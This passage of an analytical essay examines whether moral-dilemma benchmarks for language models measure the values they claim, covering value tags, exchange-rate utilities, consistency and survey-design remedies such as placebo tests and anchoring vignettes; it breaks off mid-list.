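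Thinking changed only 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be chance, because a model's three answers in the same mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Overall agreement between models was nearly the same in both modes (0.78 and 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the 21 scenarios where the models' instant verdicts had differed, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made.

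For the paraphrase test, Madur worded each of ten scenarios in two ways. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine scenarios. Jin and colleagues had found less consistency in two Llama 3 models, whose answers to two paraphrases matched 81% of the time across 14 languages. The newer models may be more consistent, but ten pairs in English are too few to show by how much.

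The demographic test used ten scenarios in three versions each. The versions differed in details such as a person's nationality, age, occupation or criminal history.

| Model | Scenarios with differing verdicts, instant (of 10) | Thinking (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 1 |

Madur concludes that thinking substantially reduces inconsistency, but GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved by only one scenario. Different verdicts also don't necessarily show bias, because a criminal record or an occupation can suggest what someone did or knows, and some of that may be relevant. To test for bias, Madur would have to state the relevant facts in all three versions.

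"Thinking" is also an ambiguous label. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, and Qwen used 2,639. A result for "thinking mode" therefore combines reasoning that runs a sentence or two with reasoning that runs several pages.

The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological. In every model, the named framework changed between modes more often than the verdict did, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. Madur compared the named frameworks with the written reasoning by counting words typical of each framework. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the named framework matched the most common vocabulary in the reasoning at least 90% of the time. It matched 58% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude, though only 25 of Claude's 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words. This check is crude, and a match shows only that the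 named framework and the reasoning agree; both could still be wrong about what drove the verdict.

### How many lives is one life worth?

The most widely discussed values inferred from models are probably the "exchange rates" that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more reliably a model prefers that outcome. To compare lives in different countries, they varied how many lives were at stake and fitted a curve for each country. A curve of this kind has the form

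U(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, one life in the first is worth e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) lives in the second. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan.

Because these exchange rates are exponential in the utility gap, a moderate shift in choices can change them a lot. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and a model chooses between one life in each of two countries. If it picks each country half the time, the exchange rate is 1. If a change of wording moves the split to 67–33, the utility gap becomes about 0.45 (assuming random variation in the gap with a standard deviation of 1). The rate is then e^0.9, or about 2.5, which sounds like contempt for one country.

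A country's name may also bring in beliefs about the people who live there. Beliefs about life expectancy cannot explain GPT-4o's ranking. People live roughly a decade longer in the United States than in Pakistan, so a model that maximised years of life saved would favour Americans. Stating that everyone has the same number of years left should widen the gap, if it changes anything. Beliefs about need are a better candidate. A model might assume that an American in danger will get help anyway, while a Pakistani will not, or that a poor family will suffer more from losing an earner. A researcher could test this by stating that everyone is 30, has the same income and will die without help. If the exchange rate then moved to 1, GPT-4o would have been responding to circumstances it associated with the countries.

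Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested a different explanation. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives on a four-point scale with no neutral option and again found a hierarchy of countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o consistently valued all lives equally. This resembles what Bigman and Gray found when people could choose equal treatment for men and women. The hierarchy may be a weak tie-breaker that appears only when the model is forced to choose, or GPT-4o may have learned that "equal" is the acceptable answer. In either case, the evidence falls well short of showing that it would trade several American lives for one Pakistani life.

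Good statistical fit doesn't show how a model interprets a descriptor. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. But a model that always associates Pakistan with greater need would be just as predictable as one that simply values Pakistanis more.

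A model that is consistent within one kind of question may also be inconsistent across different kinds. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices, either with no task or while telling them they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order, but the median exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47. If one life in country A was worth two in country B under one task, a change of that size could make it worth about five, or less than one, under another.

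The researchers conclude that such values belong to a context and not to the model as a whole. But a model writing a Reddit post may take the question to be about what a Reddit user would choose, in which case its own priorities, if it has any, need not have changed.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked factual questions, such as which of two countries has the higher life expectancy. Across the tasks, the average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries changed by only 0.4 places out of 15 on factual questions, compared with 1.9 on questions of taste, such as which country has "better vibes". So these models link country names to fairly stable beliefs about the broad divide between rich and poor countries. The details were less stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about life expectancy differed significantly in six of ten comparisons between tasks, although with 20 repetitions of every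 question, even a small difference can be significant.

### Reading, preference or format?

When a model's answer changes, the model may have read the scenario differently, it may have no settled preference, or it may be reacting to the format of the question. Researchers can separate these explanations by varying the wording, option order and stated facts independently, and repeating each version many times.

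Suppose a researcher asks a model whether to spare an executive or a homeless person. In some versions she replaces "homeless person" with "person with no fixed address", and in some she puts the executive second. She runs each version 100 times, then repeats everything with an added sentence stating that both people are equally healthy and have equally long to live. The table gives invented results for the share of runs in which the model spares the executive.

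| Explanation | "Homeless", executive first | "Homeless", executive second | "No fixed address", executive first | "No fixed address", executive second | With equal health stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different reading | 80% | 80% | 55% | 55% | 55% in every version |
| Unsettled preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% in every version |
| Sensitivity to format | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% or 10%, depending on order |

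If a model takes one label to imply facts that the other doesn't, the two labels give different results until the vignette states those facts. If the model is sensitive to format, its answer depends on the order of the options. Many researchers use both orders and average the results, so that a habit of picking the first option doesn't favour either person. But the average is 50% both for a model with no settled preference and for one that nearly always picks the first option. Researchers need to publish the results for each order so that readers can tell the two apart.

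An even split could also occur if a model assumes that the homeless person is ill in half of the runs and healthy in the other half, then chooses consistently on that basis. Repeating the question cannot distinguish this from an unsettled preference, but stating the person's health can, because the answers should then become nearly uniform. The same problem arose with people who may have pictured a kidney patient's dependent as a child on one day and as a parent on another.

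The researcher could also ask the model what it assumed a particular label meant. Takemoto asked for reasons, and Trhlik and colleagues asked for facts about countries, but neither asked this. It is best to ask both after the choice and in a separate conversation, since a model that has just chosen to sacrifice the homeless person may produce an assumption that fits that choice.

Researchers can also tell a model which values to follow and see what it chooses, a test that would be hard to run on people. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 90 dilemmas that state the consequences of each action. They shuffled the options and repeated each question ten times, with and without a ranked list of moral rules to follow. Without the list, nine of the ten models put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing total harm. All ten adapted to some extent when given the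 list, but several did not consistently follow its order.

Suppose a model pushes the man off the footbridge in five of ten runs, but does so every time when its first rule is to minimise the number of people harmed. The model evidently treats the push as saving five people, so uncertainty about the outcome probably did not cause the mixed results without the rule. If it still refuses half the time with the rule, it may be treating the outcome as uncertain or be unable to follow the rule. Asking it directly who would survive could help show which.

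Scoring can hide the difference between a model that chooses to do nothing and one that gives no usable answer. Singh and colleagues count a refusal, or an answer their software cannot parse, as a decision to do nothing. In the footbridge case, they therefore count a formatting error that makes an answer unreadable as a decision to let five people die.

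## Do benchmark value tags name the values that a model's answers express?

The labels discussed so far appear in the question, but makers of many newer benchmarks also label the answers. They attach a value tag, which is the name of a value such as honesty, to an answer option. Each time a model chooses that option, they count the choice in favour of the value. Over many dilemmas, the counts form a profile of the model, which might show that it favours honesty over loyalty. The profile describes the model's values only if the tags name what drove its choices.

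### How DailyDilemmas builds a profile

Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, tested six language models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-4 did nearly all of the writing and tagging:

1. GPT-4 received a short action collected from Reddit, such as eating food you don't like, and turned it into a three-sentence dilemma with two possible actions.
2. For each action, it wrote a story of about 80 words in which things turn out badly.
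3. It listed the people affected, directly or indirectly.
4. It named the values at stake for each of them and gave a reason for each value.
5. The researchers pooled all the values listed under an action, whoever held them, as that action's tags.

In one example, you are a dinner guest, and your friend has worked hard on a dish you dislike. In GPT-4's stories, eating the dish gives you food poisoning, and declining it hurts your friend.

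| Party | Tags for eating the dish | Tags for declining it |
|---|---|---|
| You | Respect for others' effort, self-sacrifice | Honesty, authenticity |
| Friend | Care, effort | Effort, vulnerability |
| Other guests | Observance | – |
| Health care providers | Professionalism, responsibility | – |

Some of these tags have little to do with the choice. Professionalism is included only because GPT-4's output added food poisoning, which the dilemma doesn't mention. The friend's vulnerability counts towards declining, but GPT-4's output explains it as the risk of criticism the friend took by cooking for you, which is a reason to eat. Effort appears on both sides, so it cancels out.

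A model's score on a value is the number of times it selected the value minus the number of times it neglected it, divided by the total. The researchers group the 301 values under broader headings from five theories, such as Aristotle's virtues. GPT-4-turbo scored +9.4% on truthfulness. If it answered every dilemma, it chose the option tagged with truthfulness about 55% of the time. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, scored −9.7%, though it answered only three quarters of the dilemmas.

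### Honesty or fear of being caught?

In another dilemma, you are booking a table at an expensive restaurant. If you lie and say that it's a significant anniversary, you may get better service or a better table. "Honesty" is the natural tag for telling the truth, but people might choose that option for other reasons. One person might worry that a waiter could ask how long they have been married, and that being caught would spoil the evening. Another might think it unfair to take the best table from a couple who really are celebrating.

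The way GPT-4 produced the tags makes this confusion more likely. It had to write a story in which lying turns out badly, and the obvious bad ending is that someone discovers the lie.

Models can give the same answer for different reasons, just as people can count a kidney patient's waiting time for different reasons, and the difference shows only when the details of the case change. The table gives invented figures for the share of runs in which each of three models recommends telling the truth.

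| What drives the choice | As written | Nobody could find out | Good tables for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Avoiding exposure | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Fairness to other diners | 90% | 90% | 30% |

The benchmark uses only the version in the first column, where all three models would score +80% on honesty.

### One choice, many tags

A single choice can also add to many scores. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reuses the DailyDilemmas tags to compare models' short and long answers. In its example, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is tagged with six values (honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love), and keeping quiet with three (self, independence and privacy). The paper infers that a model that chooses disclosure "implicitly prefers" the first set to the second. Taken value by value, that is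 18 preferences from one answer, including love over privacy.

Combining results from many dilemmas helps only if the tags occur in different combinations. Suppose 100 dilemmas have an option tagged "honesty", and in 60 of them the same option is also tagged "courage". A model that always picks the courageous option, and otherwise chooses at random, will pick the honest option about 80 times (60 + 20). Its honesty score will be about +60%, although honesty never affected its choices. A regression that includes all the tags could correct this only if enough dilemmas have one tag without the other.

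Some conclusions about specific values also rest on very few choices. Chiu and colleagues report that GPT-4-turbo favours transparency over privacy, contrary to OpenAI's published principle of protecting people's privacy. They weighted each tag by its relevance to the principle and added up the weights for the options the model chose. Privacy and confidentiality totalled 6.0, and the opposing values, mostly transparency, totalled 7.5. If the model had chosen privacy over transparency in one more dilemma, the totals would have been 7.0 and 6.5, reversing the conclusion. Attaching one pair of tags to the wrong options would have had the same effect.

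The researchers then instructed GPT-4-turbo to favour one side or the other. Both instructions moved it towards the options tagged with privacy, and the researchers concluded that users cannot effectively steer the model this way. But the model may have followed the instruction and chosen options it considered transparent, although they were tagged with privacy.

A more recent method allows only one tag per option, so an option can no longer collect six values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used a language model to read real dilemmas, with the benefits and drawbacks of each option, and name the "single most dominant core value" behind each option. But in the restaurant dilemma, the tagging model would have to choose between honesty and caution, and the final count would not show how close that choice was.

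### Who checks the tags?

Chiu and colleagues compared their dilemmas with 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They did not hire annotators, because some of the dilemmas could upset people. They found the three closest dilemmas for each post and judged about half of the 90 pairs to be similar. Agreement on these judgments was moderate (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For five of the posts, about 60% of the value words also appeared in some form in the readers' comments.

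The two comparisons are reasonable evidence that GPT-4 writes about conflicts people have and names values they discuss. But the scores depend on which option each value is attached to, and neither comparison tested that.

*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the values instead. Experts defined 158 value concepts, and language models wrote everyday dilemmas in Chinese for each one, 10,000 in total. Every dilemma comes with four possible actions. Two annotators judged each dilemma, and later its actions, as "Qualified" or "Unqualified", and experts settled any disagreement. Before starting, annotators had to match expert judgments on 50 practice samples with a kappa of at least 0.75.

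That is far more checking than DailyDilemmas received. The annotators judged whether the value conflict was clear and realistic and whether the actions were reasonable and relevant, but not whether choosing a particular action shows that someone holds the tagged value.

In one dilemma, tagged "environmental safety", a pesticide dealer in northern China sells highly toxic products that are polluting the rivers. In the first version, the dealer would like to switch to biological pest control, but farmers find it slow and expensive, and family and competitors object. Someone who recommends switching probably cares about the rivers or the people who drink from them. To make the dilemma more complex, annotators added that the government will ban the toxic products within three months and revoke the licence of anyone who still sells them. Because switching is now also the legal way to stay in business,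 a model could recommend it without giving any weight to the environment, which makes the tag less informative about the values behind the answer.

D2VBench's main score measures how thoroughly an answer covers a list of considerations. Models answer in their own words, and two judge models match each answer to one or more of the four actions. The judges count how many of the roughly 13 considerations listed for each matching action the answer mentions. The action that annotators thought best aligned with "universal values" has a weight of 1.5, but this weight cancels out when an answer matches only one action. An answer that recommends a worse action and covers 10 of 13 considerations therefore scores 77, while one that recommends the best action and covers 7 of 13 scores 54. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that high scores reflect more complete coverage. GPT-5.1 ranks first with an average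 of about 66, against 55 for the lowest-scoring model, but its lead may reflect thoroughness more than values.

### Repeatable scores

A benchmark's results should at least be repeatable. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring language models' values or cultural leanings and found that only three reported statistics on repeatability. It also examined four collections of scenarios, including DailyDilemmas and MoralChoice, none of which reported whether models kept the same ranking when the test conditions changed.

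The values a model expresses can depend heavily on the form of the question. In a study that Didenko and colleagues cite, researchers measured the same models' values with a questionnaire and with free-text responses to situations. The median correlation between a model's two value rankings was 0.04, so the questionnaire ranking was typically almost useless for predicting the free-text ranking.

The GYROval benchmark has 224 scenarios with two options each. One option counts as "secular" or "emancipative", a term that covers values such as autonomy and equality. Twenty models answered the scenarios under changes to the topic, the model's role, the language and the randomness of its answers. The models' ranking stayed more consistent than chance would predict under every change, especially at the top and bottom, but their scores changed a lot. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative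 option 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour.

There is less evidence for the tags. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and three experts reviewed them, but the paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed, and no human sample has answered the questions. The options also always appeared in the same order. The counted option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore look secular and emancipated on every topic and in both languages, which would help to keep its rank stable. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that such a tendency would shift a model's score, and plan to repeat the test with the order reversed. They had found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but the records don't include the pilot's size or the models tested.

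They also looked inside four small models for patterns of activity that distinguished the two kinds of answer. Adding these patterns to a model's processing reversed between 50% and 100% of its choices, which they regard as strong support for construct validity. But the counted option was nearly always second, so the patterns might represent the answer's position instead of a value. Reversing the order of the options would also distinguish between these possibilities.

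Evidence that measured values predict behaviour would be better, but the results are weak. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which models' measured values correlated at about 0.1 to 0.3 with their ratings of related actions, and another in which the correlation with behaviour in a donation task was below 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

### Dilemmas chosen because judges disagree

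Benchmark makers often want dilemmas without an obvious answer, and some use disagreement to find them. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for every combination of six moral conflicts, five relationships, five settings and five complications, such as the decision-maker knowing something that others don't. Three judge models then gave the probability that they would choose each option. The researchers kept a dilemma if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the judges' probabilities was above 0.2. This measure is zero when all the judges give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more.

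Only 196 dilemmas passed the filter. If two judges choose option A with a probability of 90% and the third with 10%, the divergence is about 0.33 (using natural logarithms), and the dilemma stays in. If all three are at 50%, the divergence is zero and the dilemma is dropped, even though it was as hard as possible for every judge. The filter therefore favours dilemmas on which judges are confident and disagree. Such disagreement can come from different values, but unclear wording would also produce it if the judges settled on different readings.

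Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of the 750 dilemmas were unclear, and that the judges disagreed enough to pass the filter on 60% of these but on only 18% of the other 600. The filter would keep 90 unclear dilemmas and 108 clear ones, a total of 198, which is close to the number it actually kept. The share of unclear dilemmas would rise from 20% before filtering to 45% after.

This does little harm to a test of whether a model can predict its own choice, since the model can predict a choice that rests on an unusual reading. It would be a serious problem for a value profile. To separate differences in values from differences in reading, researchers could ask the judges what they took the facts to be, then keep the dilemmas on which the judges agree about the facts but still choose differently.

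Chiu and colleagues selected for controversy at an earlier stage, by starting from actions that people were expected to disagree about. Some of those actions give little detail. People may disagree about "staying at a stable job", for example, because they imagine different jobs. GPT-4 then filled in the circumstances, which should have removed some of the ambiguity.

### More consistent answers, no better judgment

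We might expect a model's answers to reflect its values better as they become more consistent. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue well about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it judged better. The researchers then tested the model on other benchmarks.

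| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became about twice as consistent in the first test and no better in the other three. It also sounded more decisive, using words like "must" and "should" much more often. Showing the original model four worked examples, without any training, cut the order effect even further, to 2.1%, but that model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

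Only the fables have clearly correct answers among these tests, and the drop there was small. The result on siding with the narrator matters more for value tags. In the revised pesticide dilemma, the dealer says "I am inclined to transition to environmentally friendly practices". A model that backs whoever is telling the story will recommend switching every time, and a benchmark that counted tags would score it as consistently valuing environmental safety.

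### Can a dilemma benchmark ethics at all?

Philosophers have a more basic objection to these benchmarks. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design, so it is a "category mistake" to use them to test whether a machine behaves ethically. An image recognition benchmark, by contrast, works because someone knows what is in each picture. When philosophers use dilemmas, they change the details until people's intuitions change, then try to explain which detail made the difference and why.

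Researchers sometimes supply the missing answers from surveys such as the Moral Machine. LaCroix points out that they then measure how closely a machine's answers match people's answers on average. He accepts that this may be the best available measure of social acceptability, but objects when researchers present it as a measure of ethics.

LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answer is open to doubt, because a problem can be difficult by design and still have one, as hard mathematics problems do. But he can make his argument without that claim. The makers of an ethics benchmark have to know which answers are right, and they can know this only if they have already settled the moral question. He allows that dilemmas could serve as a test if, for example, we had established that utilitarianism is correct. D2VBench is open to this objection because its annotators choose the best action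 for each dilemma and its score gives that action extra weight.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, recommend talking about values instead of ethics, since researchers then have to say which values they mean and whose. Many benchmark makers can reply that they already do this. DailyDilemmas and GYROval have no answer key, and their scores only describe what a model tends to choose. Such a description doesn't require a right answer, so this is a good reply to the charge of a category mistake.

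Saying which value a model favours requires an accurate name for its tendency. LaCroix says that when researchers measure a proxy, it has to represent the real target. GPT-4-turbo usually chose the options that GPT-4 had tagged with truthfulness, but unless those tags are right, this doesn't show that it favours truthfulness. The two models are also closely related, so GPT-4-turbo may have scored higher than Mixtral partly because it agrees with GPT-4 about which option is the truthful one.

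A tag's name matters most when someone uses a profile to predict what a model will do elsewhere. In the restaurant example, the invented model that was honest and the one that avoided exposure both scored +80% on honesty. A company choosing between them to fill in expense claims that nobody audits would see no difference in their profiles. If they behaved as they did when nobody could discover the lie, the first would tell the truth nine times in ten and the second three times in ten.

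## Which designs detect or reduce divergent readings?

Researchers can ask respondents extra questions to detect divergent readings, or revise the text to prevent them. Doing both makes sense because only the questions show whether the revised text worked.

### Letting interviewers explain the words

The most direct remedy is to tell respondents what a word means, which strictly standardized surveys forbid interviewers to do. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested that rule in an experiment published in 1997. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, combined its results with three further conditions. Professional interviewers telephoned people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions from US government surveys. Respondents answered about invented people, using receipts, floor plans and work descriptions, so the researchers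 knew the correct answers. Half of the cases were clear, and the rest were hard to classify, such as a babysitter who works for several families but has only one job under the official definition.

In clear cases, nearly all answers were correct whatever the interviewer did. In awkward cases, 27% were correct when interviewers left the interpretation to respondents, compared with 87% when interviewers explained terms in their own words whenever they thought it necessary. The median interview took 3.4 minutes without these explanations and 11.5 minutes with them.

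An explanation helped only if it addressed the ambiguity. When interviewers gave accurate but irrelevant parts of a definition in awkward cases, only 33% of answers were correct. Conrad notes in *Conversational Interviewing*, a summary of this research, that explanations improved accuracy whether or not respondents had asked for them. But respondents who could get help asked for it in only 47% of awkward cases, so an optional definition, like the Moral Machine's description button, will probably miss many of the people who need it.

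In a national telephone survey by Conrad and Schober, interviewers gave accurate definitions on 116 of 121 questions in a sample of recordings, which eases the concern that interviewers who improvise may mislead people. Respondents who reported a purchase, such as furniture, also listed what they had bought. In the first interview, which was standardized, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second, the share was 57% when the interview was again standardized and 95% when interviewers could explain the questions.

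These questions were about facts. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, repeated ten questions, five of them about opinions, to 490 people. Respondents changed 27.8% of their opinion answers when interviewers could explain terms and 19.7% when they couldn't. The researchers take the extra changes as a sign of better understanding, but opinions have no official answer to check this against. Most of the extra change came from explaining the answer scale, such as what "extremely risky" meant. Explaining terms in the question itself made no significant difference (20% against 17%). These results support defining "executive" in a dilemma less strongly than the factual results do. Defining an answer scale can also push people towards a particular answer.

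### Asking everyone what they had in mind

Researchers can use an online questionnaire to put an open-ended probe, such as "Whom did you picture?", to far more people than they could interview. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, asked 100 people to rate how relevant various considerations were in a series of traffic scenarios and to explain their answers. They point out that "age" can stand for several considerations, including vulnerability and the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life.

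The study's most useful result here is that participants mostly said disabled pedestrians deserve protection because they are less able to get out of the way. That reason is partly a belief about who would survive, but a researcher who saw only the choices might have concluded that participants valued disabled people's lives more highly. The study doesn't report how many participants gave this explanation, and all participants were under 35. They also rated a ready-made list of considerations, which may have suggested some of the explanations.

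Researchers can also ask closed questions, whose answers are easier to count. Recall questions test whether respondents remember what the text said, and belief questions measure what they think is true. Someone can correctly recall that the passenger left behind will die and still not believe it. Li and Gulotty's *Information Exposure and Belief Manipulation in Survey Experiments* reviewed 67 papers from three political science journals and found that only nine had checked whether respondents took in the information that mattered to the theory. In the few papers with usable figures, the share of respondents who passed ranged from 29% to 93%.

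### A country called a democracy

Placebo tests use belief questions to check that a label has not changed other beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues ran ten such tests in an experiment on the "democratic peace", the observation that democracies rarely fight one another. One proposed explanation is that voters dislike attacking democracies.

In a July 2015 survey, 3,080 Americans recruited online read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. For a random half, the country was a democracy, and for the others it was not. Respondents then said whether they would support using military force against the country.

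The researchers also varied the rest of the text. The basic version said little else about the country. A second version added its military strength, trade and alliances. A third described a chance event that decided whether the country stayed democratic. In this version, the country had been a fragile democracy two years earlier when an officer shot at its president. In one variant, the bullet hit his head, he died and the army seized power. In the other, it hit his shoulder and democracy survived. Across these versions, some respondents also read an instruction to consider the situation in general, not any specific country in the news.

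The placebo questions covered the country's region, income, religion, race, oil reserves and military spending, and its alliance, trade, joint military exercises and investment with the United States. They concerned conditions ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat those conditions as results of the country's present government.

| What respondents read | Effect of "democracy" on the ten background beliefs |
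|---|---|
| Basic text | All ten shifted |
| Instruction to think abstractly | Similar shifts to those without the instruction |
| Added details | Smaller shifts for alliance and trade, which the text stated, and for the related exercises and investment; large shifts for region, income, religion, race and oil |
| Chance event | Much smaller shifts for most beliefs, and none detectably larger than in the other versions |

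In the basic version, respondents thought the democracy was more likely to be rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States, as real democracies tend to be. The instruction to think abstractly gave them no reason to expect anything else. The chance event did give them a reason, because a few centimetres in a bullet's path have nothing to do with a country's religion or oil. It balanced respondents' beliefs even about alliance and trade better than stating them in the description did.

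In every version, respondents were less willing to attack a democracy, which was the main conclusion. The estimated effect was slightly larger with the chance event than without it. A failed placebo test therefore shows only that the experiment has not yet excluded other explanations, not that its conclusion is false.

The chance event had its own possible flaw, because respondents might sympathise with a president who had survived a shooting. Dafoe and colleagues therefore wrote another version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy. Respondents were again less willing to attack the democracy. Since the leader died in this version, sympathy for a survivor cannot explain both results.

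### Childcare and welfare

A chance event works less well if respondents can infer something from its outcome. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues asked whether people would accept a time-consuming promotion if their employer subsidised childcare. Among the 771 people who read the basic version, the subsidy changed every background belief tested. Respondents may have assumed, for instance, that such a firm was friendlier to families. In a second version, with 1,003 people, the firm gave out free childcare places by lottery, and respondents read that they had won or lost. The differences in background beliefs were smaller in this version but did not disappear.

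The researchers suspect that winners and losers disagreed because the text omitted the odds. Suppose respondents think it equally likely that the firm has places for 90% of applicants or for only 10%. A winner should then conclude that there is a 90% chance that the higher figure is correct, and a loser that there is a 10% chance. Although the lottery is random, its result is evidence about the employer. If the text had given the odds, winners and losers would have had no reason to disagree.

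Some attributes, such as race, cannot plausibly be assigned by lottery. Dafoe and colleagues also repeated the study of Black and white welfare applicants, using names such as Emily or Latoya to signal race. The original study had included an assessment of the applicant as a "poor" or "excellent" worker to rule out beliefs about work ethic as an explanation. In the repeat, 156 respondents saw the basic version and 312 saw the version with the assessment. The assessment reduced the differences by name in most background beliefs, including beliefs about work experience and criminal convictions. But respondents still differed by name in whether they thought the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child, so racial animus was not the only remaining explanation.

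Small samples make placebo tests too easy to pass. If 78 people read each name and about half of them hold a given belief, the difference between the groups must reach roughly 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. A researcher who finds no significant difference should report how large a difference the test could have missed.

### Blocking one inference

When a researcher suspects that respondents are making a particular inference, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, recommend giving the relevant detail to a random part of the sample and withholding it from the rest. In one of their examples, respondents who learn only that a US Supreme Court nominee is Black may infer that the nominee is a Democrat. Respondents who are also told the nominee's party don't have to guess.

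Suppose a nominee's race changes support by 12 points when the text leaves out the nominees' party, but by only 3 points when it says that both are Democrats. Acharya and colleagues call the 9-point difference the "eliminated effect". In their own data, the party that respondents inferred explained most of the effect of race.

Because this design assigns the detail at random, it has an advantage over asking people to guess the party and comparing those who guess differently, who probably differ in their politics too. But the 9 points can combine two effects that the design can't separate. Some respondents may have inferred the party from race, and others may care less about race once they know the party. The design also assumes that reading "Democrat" has the same effect as inferring it, which would be wrong if the word made people think the study was about party loyalty.

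Adding a detail to a dilemma could also enlarge an effect rather than reduce it. When Acharya and colleagues reanalysed an earlier democratic peace experiment, the difference between democracies and other countries was larger when the text gave information about the threat.

### Anchoring vignettes

Respondents can also differ in how they use an answer scale. Gary King and three colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes to address this in 2004. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several invented people, who are described identically to every respondent. In the best-known example, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did. The order reversed when the researchers compared each self-rating with the same respondent's ratings of the invented people.

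A dilemma researcher could do the same with ratings of how acceptable an act is. Suppose northerners rate pushing the man off the footbridge 5 out of 7 on average, and southerners rate it 3. Both groups also rate a driver who breaks the speed limit to get an injured child to hospital, with averages of 6 and 4. Each group rates the push one point below the driver's act, so by that comparison they judge the push alike.

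The correction assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for the anchor and the main question, and that everyone interprets the anchor the same way. If southerners picture the driver racing through a crowded village, their lower rating is for a different event, and the correction may hide a real disagreement about the push. Anchors therefore can't fix an ambiguous label, because the labels in the anchor may be just as ambiguous.

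### What the better designs cost

Every added detail makes the text longer, and tired respondents may skim it. Details can also combine into something that respondents don't believe. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. A dilemma might describe a homeless person who is in perfect health and has as long to live as an executive. Such a person could exist, but some respondents will reject the description without saying so. Researchers can leave out implausible combinations, but the more details they add, the fewer plausible combinations remain.

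Specifying a detail to control one background belief can increase differences in another. If the text places the country in the Middle East, the label "democracy" is a stronger clue to the country's religion than it is for the world as a whole, because the two are more closely related in that region. Naming a real country does not solve the problem either, since naming Iran in a related experiment reduced differences in background beliefs without eliminating them.

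The most serious drawback is that a new text may change the question being studied. The assassination story is about fragile democracies, and how Americans feel about attacking those may be a poor guide to how they would feel about attacking Belgium. Dafoe and colleagues recommend using several different chance events. They also note that texts with added details are less general than they look, since respondents to all three versions thought the country was more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe.

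### Redesigning the ferry dilemma

The ferry researcher can use these methods to improve on her labels, "executive" and "cleaner". All the results below are invented.

She first writes down the intended reading: the executive earns about $250,000 a year, the cleaner earns about $25,000, and they are otherwise alike. She then looks for background beliefs to test. By Dafoe and colleagues' criteria, a good candidate is a belief that the label could plausibly shift, that could affect the choice, and that does not result from the passenger's wealth. She decides to test beliefs about whether each passenger has children and whether each has a long-standing illness. Illness is less suitable because poverty can cause it.

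For the pretest, she interviews 20 people and then asks 300 more online to describe the passengers they pictured. Two assistants code the descriptions without seeing the choices. About a quarter of respondents describe the executive as a junior employee, and many mention the cleaner's children. So there are two problems, and she tests a change for each. She randomly assigns 4,000 new respondents to four versions:

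1. the original job titles
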